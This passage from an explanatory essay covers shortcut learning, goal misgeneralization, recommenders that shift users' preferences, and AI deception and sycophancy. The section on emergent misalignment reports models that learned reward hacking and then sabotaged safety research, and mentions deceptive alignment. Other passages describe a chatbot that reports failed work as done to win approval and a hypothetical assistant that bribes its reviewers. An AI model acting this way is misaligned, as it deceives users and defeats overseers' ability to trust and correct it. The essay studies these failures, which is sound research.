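| Flight | Real preferences (price −1, stop −5, night −3) | Inferred preferences (price +1, stop −5, night +2) |
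|---|---|---|
| Non-stop at night, price 7 (chosen) | −10 | 9 |
| One stop, at night, price 4 | −12 | 1 |
| One stop, by day, price 8 | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of preferences give the chosen flight the highest score and explain the other booking in the example. But an assistant with the inferred preferences would pick an expensive non-stop night flight over a cheap non-stop daytime flight.

D'Amour and colleagues measured how much a language model's stereotypes depend on chance. They trained the language model BERT five times on the same text, then trained each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine things like a network's starting values. All of them did about equally well on the standard test, where their scores had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human judgements.

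The researchers then checked whether each model rated a sentence about a doctor, for example, as more similar to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. They compared these associations with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation was about 0.3 for some models and 0.7 for others. Accuracy on the standard test was at best weakly related to how much a model relied on gender, so a developer who chose the most accurate model could still have chosen one that relied heavily on stereotypes.

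### When 95% of cases fit the shortcut

A shortcut can win even without an exact tie between rules. Suppose a developer wants a program to tell waterbirds from landbirds and has 1,000 photographs, 500 of each. In 950 of them, waterbirds appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land. In the other 50, the backgrounds are swapped. The table shows how often three rules are right.

| Rule | 950 typical photographs | 50 exceptions | All 1,000 |
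|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the background | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Go by the bird's shape, if the program reads it correctly 90% of the time | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Go by the bird's shape, if the program always reads it correctly | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the program can always identify the shape, the intended rule is more accurate than the background shortcut on these data, but only by five percentage points. A method that learns backgrounds much more easily than shapes might still end up with the shortcut. If the program identifies the shape correctly only 90% of the time, the shortcut is more accurate.

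Combining background and shape doesn't help either. Suppose errors in reading the shape are equally common in front of both backgrounds. The background then favours one kind of bird by 19 to 1 and the shape by only 9 to 1, so the most accurate program follows the background whenever they disagree. It gets 95% of all photographs right but misclassifies every bird in front of the background that is unusual for its kind. If half the birds were in front of their unusual background, its accuracy would fall to 50%, while a program that went by shape would still be right 90% of the time.

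D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification. One of their examples is a model that diagnosed skin cancer partly from ink marks that doctors drew around suspicious spots. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training data because they reflected the doctors' judgement. A structural failure is closer to specification gaming than CoinRun is, because the shortcut raises average accuracy on the training data. But the labels are still correct, and the remedy is to change which cases count toward that average.

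In the bird example, that remedy works once the exceptions make up more than 10% of the total, because relying on the background then gives the right answer less than 90% of the time. The developer could pass that threshold by collecting more exceptions or by giving each one slightly more than twice the weight of a typical photograph.

### Training for the worst-off group

A more general way to change which cases count is to train a model for the group on which it does worst. Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, instead minimize

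max over groups g of (average loss in group g).

In the bird example, the background rule is wrong on every exception, while the shape rule is wrong on 10% of each group. Training to minimize error in the worst-off group would therefore favor the shape rule.

Their experiments include a real version of the bird example with the same 95% split. Only 56 of its 4,795 training photographs show waterbirds on land. In a second task, the model must tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men are rare. In a third, it must decide whether two sentences contradict each other, and words like "never" appear more often in contradictions.

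| Task | Average accuracy, ordinary training | Worst group, ordinary training | Average accuracy, worst-group training | Worst group, worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0% | 63.7% | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 94.9% | 47.8% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Contradictions | 82.8% | 66.4% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Worst-group training lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points and raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points. A bird model that relied only on the shortcut would have scored 0% on its worst group. The model with ordinary training scored far higher than that, so it must have used the birds' shapes to some extent.

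Worst-group training works only if the model can't memorize its training examples. A large network can get every training example right, including the exceptions, which leaves the method with almost nothing to improve. In the hair-colour task, it made no difference until Sagawa and colleagues either penalized large weights or stopped training early.

The developer must also know which groups matter and label the training examples accordingly, although the labels need not be perfect. In another experiment on hair colour, the researchers replaced the label for sex with one for lipstick and added four irrelevant features. With these labels, accuracy on the worst-performing of the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right labels and 37.8% with ordinary training.

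The original CoinRun training had no exceptions, so worst-group training could not have helped. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the program became much more likely to go for it. Shah and colleagues found that a program trained with the coin in varying positions within the last fifth of the level could also find coins anywhere else. But a little variety isn't always enough. In a maze game that kept the goal within an area near the top right corner, the program still relied on location unless that area was quite large.

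These changes to CoinRun and the reweighting of the bird photographs both increase the influence of training cases where the two rules disagree. A developer can add such cases only after working out what the misleading feature might be, which Shah and colleagues consider the main difficulty. With the chest X-rays, for example, worst-group training closed gaps between patients in the original data, but new hospitals differed in ways the groups didn't capture.

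### Language models that generalize too broadly

Language models can also learn an unintended rule from a handful of examples. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten examples of arithmetic problems with two unknown quantities each. In every example, the model asked the user for the missing values before answering. When the researchers then asked Gopher to work out 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. All ten examples fitted both "ask for unknown values" and "ask at least one question before answering". The prompt also included an instruction to answer once all the values were known, but this was not enough to exclude the second rule.

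In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, including some that recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to many other kinds.

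One explanation is that the training examples fitted both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "harm the user", and covered no other topics that could have distinguished the two. In a control experiment that supports this explanation, the researchers kept the insecure code but had users request it for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples rarely misbehaved on other topics. The new examples no longer fitted the broad rule because nobody was harmed in them.

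Anthropic found something similar in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users. When Anthropic told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

Emergent misalignment is only partly a case of goal misgeneralization, because the feedback was also incorrect. It rewarded insecure code or cheating, which an ordinary user would not want. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that both problems can occur in the same system. In these experiments, the incorrect feedback explains the bad code, and underspecification helps explain why the misbehaviour spread to other topics. Changing the instructions reduced the spread even though the feedback stayed the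 same, which suggests that the two problems can need separate remedies.

### Whether a classifier has a goal

Shortcuts occur mostly in classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization only in terms of behaviour, so the definition can apply to classifiers even though it may seem odd to say that a classifier has a goal. They reinterpret several known shortcuts as goal misgeneralization, including one in a classifier whose training photographs of wolves all had snow in them. It labelled any picture with snow as a wolf and any other as a husky, so its behaviour fits the goal of detecting snow.

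Langosco and colleagues are more cautious about classifiers, where they consider it difficult to tell a wrong goal from a lack of ability. In a game, they can separate what a program knows about its environment from the reward it pursues. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses the stricter notion of internally represented goals, which a system learns and uses to guide its behaviour. By that standard, a snow detector probably has no goal, because it makes no plans and does nothing to bring about more snow.

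This affects the severity of the failure more than its origin. The CoinRun program took many steps to reach the end of the level and got past obstacles on the way. A more capable system could use all its abilities for the wrong purpose. Shah and colleagues imagine a programming assistant whose goal is to get people to accept its code. At first it does this by writing good code, but eventually it steals money to bribe them. A classifier that relies on a shortcut makes one wrong decision at a time, although thousands of such decisions can do great harm. Measures against planning or concealment would help with the assistant but not with the classifier.

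### Which remedies carry over

Shortcut learning and the CoinRun failure are closely similar in structure. In both, the training signal is correct, but a misleading feature accompanies the intended one during training, and the model learns to rely on the misleading feature. Later, that feature no longer coincides with the intended outcome.

| Failure | More data of the same kind | More weight on exceptions or the worst-off group | Better labels |
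|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples of a group | Helps | May help, but adds no information | Not needed |
| Records of prejudice | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Helps |
| Shortcut | Helps little | Helps | Not needed |
| Goal misgeneralization in CoinRun | Doesn't help | Helps once there are exceptions | Not needed |

Shortcuts and goal misgeneralization therefore share a mechanism with respect to changes in the training data. They also get worse under similar conditions, such as a lack of exceptions or a misleading feature that is easy to learn. There is some evidence that the usual ways to improve generalization can backfire in both. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives a theoretical example in which a system with the wrong goal gets better at predicting the world and then pursues that goal more competently. In the bird task, Sagawa and colleagues found that a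 strong penalty on large model weights, which normally prevents memorization, made ordinary training less accurate on exceptions. Accuracy on the worst group fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. This similarity is weaker than the shared remedy because the causes differ: the bird model did worse because it could no longer memorize exceptions.

Having too few examples of a group mostly makes a program incompetent, like the CoinRun program that dies on an obstacle. A program that has never learned what a group's faces look like needs more of those faces, but it has no wrong rule to unlearn. The error rate gives a hint about which problem a system has. A system that lacks ability will often do no worse than chance, while one that follows a shortcut can be wrong in nearly every case where the shortcut fails. The hint is unreliable because an incompetent program may also give the same answer whenever it is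 unsure, which can push its error rate above chance.

A model that learns prejudice from past decisions is an example of specification gaming in the loose sense, like the healthcare algorithm. Suppose managers always rejected qualified women, and a hiring tool predicts the managers' decisions perfectly. The tool makes no errors for women or men when measured against those decisions, so even worst-group training would leave it unchanged. Correcting it requires a different label, such as job performance, which may also be biased if the same managers assessed it.

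Real datasets can have several of these problems at once. In the bird task, the 56 waterbirds on land were exceptions to a misleading correlation and were also too few to learn from easily. Even after worst-group training, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 percentage points lower on new photographs than on the training set, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. A company that wanted to repair a hiring tool might likewise have to correct its labels first, then find more examples of successful women, and then check for shortcuts. Doing this in the wrong order could make the tool worse, because giving extra weight to women's past applications before the labels were corrected would also give extra weight to the managers' prejudice.

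## Recommenders that influence the users they learn from

The posts a recommender shows people can change what they click on next, and those clicks become its training data. By contrast, the X-rays and bird photographs in the previous section stayed the same however a model classified them.

### How a recommender learns from clicks

Many social media platforms rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning any recorded reaction, such as a like, a reply or time spent watching. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and whether a user would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes.

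The training data are records of past recommendations. Each record describes a user and a post, and its labels are the reactions that followed. A model learns to predict how likely each reaction is, and a common way to combine the predictions is a weighted sum,

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + …,

with weights that the company chooses. Suppose a like counts for 1 and a reply for 20. A post with a 20% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply scores 0.24. One with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.30, so it comes first, even if the replies are angry. Engagement is a proxy for what users want to see, and it can be a poor one.

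Engineers regularly retrain a recommender on users' new reactions. If the posts it recommended have changed the users, the new model learns from the changed users. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call a distribution shift that a system causes through its own behaviour "auto-induced distributional shift". A recommender can change who uses the platform, for instance by driving moderate people away with inflammatory posts, or change what each person is interested in.

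Either change can make a recommender look better without improving its predictions for anyone. Suppose a model correctly predicts 90% of clicks for half its users and 60% for the other half, so its overall accuracy is 75%. If the less predictable half leaves, accuracy rises to 90%.

How far ahead the system optimizes also matters. A short-sighted recommender picks whatever is most likely to get a reaction now. One that uses reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over weeks can also score higher by showing a post that gets no reaction but makes the user easier to please later. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that YouTube, Meta and other platforms seemed to be considering a switch to such long-term methods. One of the original reasons for using these methods was to reduce clickbait.

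### Exploited weaknesses, changed preferences and false beliefs

A recommender can exploit a weakness that a user already has. For example, it might steer someone into a long video series because people dislike abandoning something they have put hours into. The user's tastes stay the same, but the user spends time on something they don't much enjoy.

A recommender can also change what the user wants. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because the platform has more content for them or because people with strong tastes click more. A system that maximizes long-term engagement could therefore increase it by moving users toward those preferences.

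A third possibility is that the recommender causes false beliefs. People who have seen a fake news story once tend to find it more believable later, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Even true stories can mislead, since someone who sees only accurate reports of recent plane crashes may come to believe that flying is dangerous.

These failures need different remedies. Asking users which posts they value can reveal exploitation, because people often regret what they clicked on. It works less well when the recommender has changed users' preferences, since they may sincerely approve of the new feed. It does little about false beliefs, because people can value a post that misinforms them.

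### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing a person's judgement or exploiting weaknesses in it, but definitions differ. Carroll and colleagues describe four features a definition might use and don't settle on a single combination.

| Feature | Meaning | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing the user increases the system's reward in training | The system may never learn to act on it |
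| Intent | The system's behaviour fits a process of planning how the influence serves some objective | Researchers don't agree on how to measure it |
| Covertness | The user is unaware of how the system is trying to influence them | A user may know some facts about the system but not others |
| Harm | The user would have been better off without the influence | Someone has to decide what would have happened otherwise |

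Intent here separates a system that reliably influences people to get a result from one that influences them by chance. For example, recommenders sometimes show random posts to learn how people react, and one of those posts might mislead somebody. A definition without intent could count that accident as manipulation. Intent in this sense does not imply that the system is conscious, and it does not excuse the designers.

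A harder case is a feed that makes a user angrier with posts that contain no falsehoods. The system has an incentive to do this if anger leads to more replies. Intent is doubtful, because a short-sighted recommender can favour such posts just by learning that this user replies to them, without planning to make anyone angry. The influence is probably covert, since the user may know that the feed is personalized but not that it favours posts that enrage them. Whether it is harmful depends on which feed the user would have seen instead. Anger about a real injustice could lead someone to act on it, and a different feed might have left them ignorant of it. So the feed is manipulative under a definition based on incentive and covertness, but perhaps not under one that requires intent or harm. It isn't necessarily deceptive either, unless the user comes to believe something false, such as that most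 people in the other party are as hostile as the ones in the feed.

Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They classify influence that a person knows about as persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if not. But they also describe coercion as leaving a person only one acceptable option, and a user who knows exactly what the feed is doing, dislikes it and keeps scrolling could close the app. This case isn't manipulation, persuasion or coercion by their definitions, although it is close to what people mean by a compulsive habit. This is a good reason not to make covertness a strict requirement for manipulation.

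A definition that requires only intent would cover too much. A tutoring program that plans the order of maths exercises intends to change what its students believe, and that is why they use it. Also requiring harm would exclude the tutor, but only because nearly everyone agrees that learning maths is good. There is no such agreement about whether a recommender should make people more left-wing or more religious.

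### Simulated users

Simulations let researchers see users' preferences directly, which is impossible on a real platform. Krueger and colleagues used simulations to test whether short-sighted training keeps a system from exploiting its influence on the future. In one test, a program repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Defecting added half a point immediately but subtracted a full point in the next round. Since training rewarded only the current round, the program should have learned to defect, and with ordinary training it did.

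The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Many of the programs learned to cooperate, probably because those that had cooperated earlier had better scores when they were compared. Something similar could happen at a company that trains only short-sighted recommenders but keeps whichever version makes the most money over several months.

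On a simulated news site, the same method increased accuracy faster but also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in programs with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that weak recommenders can't learn to improve their scores by changing users' interests. Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the programs among separate groups of users so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. That worked in the simple tests but not on the news site.

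Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study a recommender that changes users' opinions to get more engagement later. They define an algorithm as exploiting user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

Their simulated recommender showed each user 30 posts from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A "strong left" user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. They assumed, based on research into polarization, that posts from the opposing side made users more partisan. The recommender learned to test a user's reactions first, then show mostly posts from the side the user disliked, and finally show mostly posts from the user's own side. With a centrist user, whom it could not polarize,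 it mostly showed what that user already liked.

An example with invented numbers shows why this strategy can increase clicks. Suppose each right-wing post makes the strong left user 10% more likely to click on a left-wing post than before, up to the simulation's limit of 75%. Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average, while seven right-wing posts followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18. With only eight posts to show, starting with right-wing posts never increases total clicks, so a program that planned no more than eight posts ahead would have no reason to do it.

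Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a crude alternative earned similar rewards by choosing sources at random for the first third of the posts and then sticking with the most successful one. Tampering was therefore barely necessary, yet repeated training kept producing it. They also argue that most remedies for reward tampering, where a system interferes with its own reward function, would not help, because in their simulation the user changes while the reward function stays the same.

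*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a remedy that a company would apply before releasing a recommender. The company would use records of past behaviour to predict how the recommender would change users' preferences, and penalize changes that differ too much from ones the company considers safe. In the paper's simulation, users gradually adopt preferences that are easier to satisfy. The table shows how good the recommended items are according to users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and those they would have developed with a random recommender (higher is better).

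| Preferences used as the standard | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| At the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| With a random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its choices were worthless by users' original standards. The penalty fixed that but reduced engagement by 30%. The paper calls this reduction slight, though a company that depends on advertising might not. The improvement in the last two rows is unsurprising, because the penalized system was trained to do well on those measures.

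In all three studies, the researchers specified how the simulated users change. The simulations show that training can produce a recommender that finds and exploits a weakness in how users change, if one exists, but they don't show that real users have such a weakness.

### What Twitter's algorithm selected

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's algorithm to test whether ranking by engagement gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 US users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from.

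The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 for political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Reading them made users feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

Users said they wanted to see the algorithm's tweets very slightly more than the recent ones (0.06). But they valued its political tweets less than the recent political ones (−0.18), even though Twitter had found in its own tests that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. This is fairly good evidence that the ranking exploits reactions that users don't endorse. Because the audit looked at a single moment, it isn't evidence that the ranking changes what users want.

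Ranking by stated preference has its own problem. When Milli and colleagues picked the ten tweets each user valued most, the tweets contained less anger and hostility. But most of the reduction came from removing tweets by the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

### Effects on political attitudes

The largest experiments found no effect on attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), some Facebook and Instagram users were given a chronological feed instead of the usual ranking during the 2020 US election. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their polarization and political attitudes did not detectably change over periods of up to three months. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*,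 researchers cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* recounts that removing reshared posts had no effect on attitudes either.

YouTube experiments suggest the same thing. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* compared an even mix of recommendations with ones that mostly matched the political slant of the last video. But participants watched at most five videos in one session.

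Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to rerank the feeds of 1,256 people for a week before the 2024 US election. One experiment moved posts with hostile or antidemocratic political content down the feed, and the other added more of them. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than the control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Each difference is roughly the size of the change in the United States over three years, but the estimates are imprecise, and the true effects could be close to zero. People who saw fewer of these posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, and people who saw more felt angrier and sadder,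 but these effects had disappeared by the survey at the end.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own ranking by randomly assigning 4,965 US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, separately for people who had previously used the chronological feed and those who had used the algorithmic one.

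| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. The effects on opinions are small. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

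The difference between the two columns could explain why the Facebook and Instagram experiments found no effect. Users who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, and people keep seeing the accounts they follow after they return to a chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off therefore tests only whether any influence it had can be reversed. Another possible explanation is that the 24% of participants who had chosen the chronological feed react differently from other people. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not remove the difference, but unmeasured traits could still explain it.

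Even the positive result doesn't show user tampering. The algorithm may have promoted conservative posts because they got more reactions, because of its owner's preferences or for some other reason. To show tampering, researchers would need evidence that the system chose those posts because they changed users in a way that increased later engagement. Getting that evidence probably requires access to the model and its training data, which platforms rarely give to outsiders.

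### Why short experiments can miss slow change

An effect that builds up over years may be too small to detect in weeks. If a feed shifted its users' opinions by 0.1 standard deviations a year, the shift after seven weeks would be about 0.01, far smaller than any effect Gauthier and colleagues could detect. After five years at the same rate, it would be 0.5.

Experiments on individual users also miss changes that affect everyone. If angry posts reach more people, writers learn to produce more of them, and these then appear in chronological feeds too. Both groups in an experiment would see them, so comparing the groups would not reveal the effect. Years of algorithmic ranking before an experiment cause a similar problem, because they may already have shaped the control group's habits.

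These are reasons to doubt that the null results rule out slow change, but they are not evidence that slow change happens. The experiments count against the idea that changing the ranking for a few weeks would make most people noticeably more or less polarized.

### The 2026 verdicts

Courts have considered a different harm. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively since childhood. The jurors found that both companies were negligent in designing or operating their platforms, that this negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, and that the companies had failed to warn of the dangers (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*). Meta's share of the damages was $4.2 million and Google's was $1.8 million (Reuters,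 *Meta, Google lose California case over social media harm to kids*, 2026). A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a separate child safety case (TheWrap, *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million*).

The Los Angeles verdict concerns one person's depression and anxiety, so it doesn't conflict with experiments that found no average effect on political attitudes. It also provides little evidence about recommendation algorithms in particular. EPIC's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in landmark social media addiction case*, an account by a privacy group that supports such lawsuits, lists endless scrolling, push notifications and algorithms among the addictive features. A platform could have the first two without learning anything from its users. Negligence also depends on how carefully a company acted, so the jurors could find against Meta and Google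 without deciding whether a recommender had learned to change what K.G.M. wanted.

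## Deceptive AI, and what it shares with recommenders

A chatbot can learn from its users' reactions much as a recommender does. But a recommender mostly chooses among posts other people wrote, while a chatbot writes its own replies and so can learn to make false statements.

### Deception with and without intent

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. An AI system meets this definition if it causes false beliefs in a regular pattern, and that pattern comes from optimizing for something besides accuracy, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. The system doesn't need to have beliefs or goals.

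*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a stricter definition. A system S deceives a person T about a statement if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T falsely believes the statement, and
3. S does not believe it.

Roughly, S intends an outcome if that outcome is reason enough for S to behave as it does rather than in some other way. In the paper's example, a weak player makes its opponent think it is strong, so the opponent doesn't attack. Belief and intention here refer only to behaviour, so this definition doesn't require consciousness either.

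| Case | Without intent | With intent |
|---|---|---|
| A poker program bluffs | Deception | Deception |
| A chatbot reports a failed booking as successful because users then rate it higher | Deception | Deception, if the chatbot treats the booking as failed |
| A chatbot repeats a popular myth from its training text | Deception | Not deception, if the chatbot treats the myth as true |
| A chatbot gets a date wrong by accident | Not deception | Not deception |

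Park and colleagues count repeating a popular myth as deception because the system imitates text instead of aiming for accuracy. That seems too broad, since a person who repeats a myth in good faith is only mistaken. Their definition is useful for finding harm, because users are misled either way, but less useful for comparing mechanisms, because it groups several under one word.

### Sycophancy, learned falsehoods and strategic deception

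Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A sycophantic answer may still be true, for instance if the model praises a good poem only because its author wants praise.

A model can also learn to make false claims because they win approval, whatever the user's opinions are. For example, a chatbot may get a high rating for saying it finished a job when it didn't, because the person rating it can't see what happened.

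In strategic deception, a system causes false beliefs to protect its own goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes a version called deceptive alignment. A trained system might pursue an objective that differs from the one training rewards. If it knows enough about the training objective, it can seem to serve that objective better than it does. According to *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), strategic deception requires a system to recognize its own situation (such as whether a conversation is a test), choose actions for their expected consequences, and work out what other people believe.

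Researchers have measured sycophancy most. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews this work, including a finding by Perez and colleagues that larger language models more often repeat a user's preferred answer. Cheng and colleagues found that AI systems giving advice about personal relationships approve of users' actions more often than humans do, even when the actions are unsafe or unethical. Their study, published in *Science* in March 2026 and also cited in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), found that sycophantic AI made people less inclined to help others and more dependent on it. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 *Nature* paper, which found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

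According to Park and colleagues, Perez and colleagues also found that models repeat common misconceptions more often to users who seem less educated. An ethics researcher would recognize this as worse service for one group.

"Sycophancy" may be a case of jingle, where one name is used for different things. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, which separates sycophantic behaviours by their causes. If these behaviours are separate, a model that stops flattering users might still give in when they dispute a correct answer.

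Researchers often measure deception with games or simulated tasks. *Four Bridges* (2026), which measures how prone models are to deceive in a game with several players, cites a 2026 finding that leading models easily break public promises for their own benefit. Such results show that models will deceive other players when winning is their assigned goal. They are weaker evidence that a model would deceive its developer to protect a different goal.

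### The GPT-4o update

The clearest case of approval-seeking in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24, 2025, and began withdrawing it four days later because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

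OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

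Invented numbers show how harmless-looking changes can add up to a problem. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on approval, the rewards are

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.6w
flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w.

The honest reply scores higher as long as w, the weight on approval, is below 0.5. Suppose w starts at 0 and three changes each raise it by 0.2. After any one change, the honest reply still leads, 0.76 to 0.58. After all three, the flattering reply leads, 0.74 to 0.68.

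OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers found the model "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched the update because users had reacted well. The A/B test measured thumbs-up clicks, stated preferences and usage, so it missed much the same things as the new reward signal. Similarly, the healthcare algorithm passed its tests because developers compared its predictions with costs.

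OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company calls it an early assessment and writes that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Withdrawing the update reversed all the changes at once, so the rollback doesn't show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. Comparing two models that differed only in that signal would provide much better evidence.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That might help if people tire of flattery. But in simulations of recommenders, optimizing for the long term is what made changing users' preferences worthwhile. Long-term satisfaction is a safer target only if the model can't increase it by making users easier to satisfy.

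### The states' lawsuits

Several US states have since sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, describes sycophancy as "a design feature" that is particularly dangerous for adolescents. PPC Land reports that the complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o's replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". It also mentions an analysis in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is weak evidence of sycophancy, since "yes" may be the right answer to most of the questions people ask.

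Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot abuses this trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan attacks. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect, but that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. California sued in November, accusing the company of deceptive safety claims, as Scripps News reported in *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The states' claims are allegations, not court findings.

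In the suits, "deceptive" describes both what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT's safety and what ChatGPT told its users. Proof of one deception would not prove the other, because a company could mislead people about an honest chatbot or be candid about a sycophantic one.

*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) connects the suits to earlier ones against social media companies, including Meta, which agreed to an $18 billion settlement in August 2026. States rely on consumer protection laws in both kinds of case. Those laws concern harm to customers, so their use against both products is weak evidence that the failure mechanisms are the same.

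The states' explanations of the cause suggest two different mechanisms. A document on the Iowa Attorney General's website describes models that exploit quirks in human evaluators instead of improving their replies, which is how a safety researcher would describe reward hacking. Florida's phrase "design feature" suggests instead that OpenAI wanted the sycophancy. If so, the model did what its developer intended, and the failure was a conflict of interest between the company and its users. OpenAI quickly withdrew the update, which suggests that it did not want that much sycophancy, but a milder form may still have suited the company.

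### Simulated users who reward bad advice

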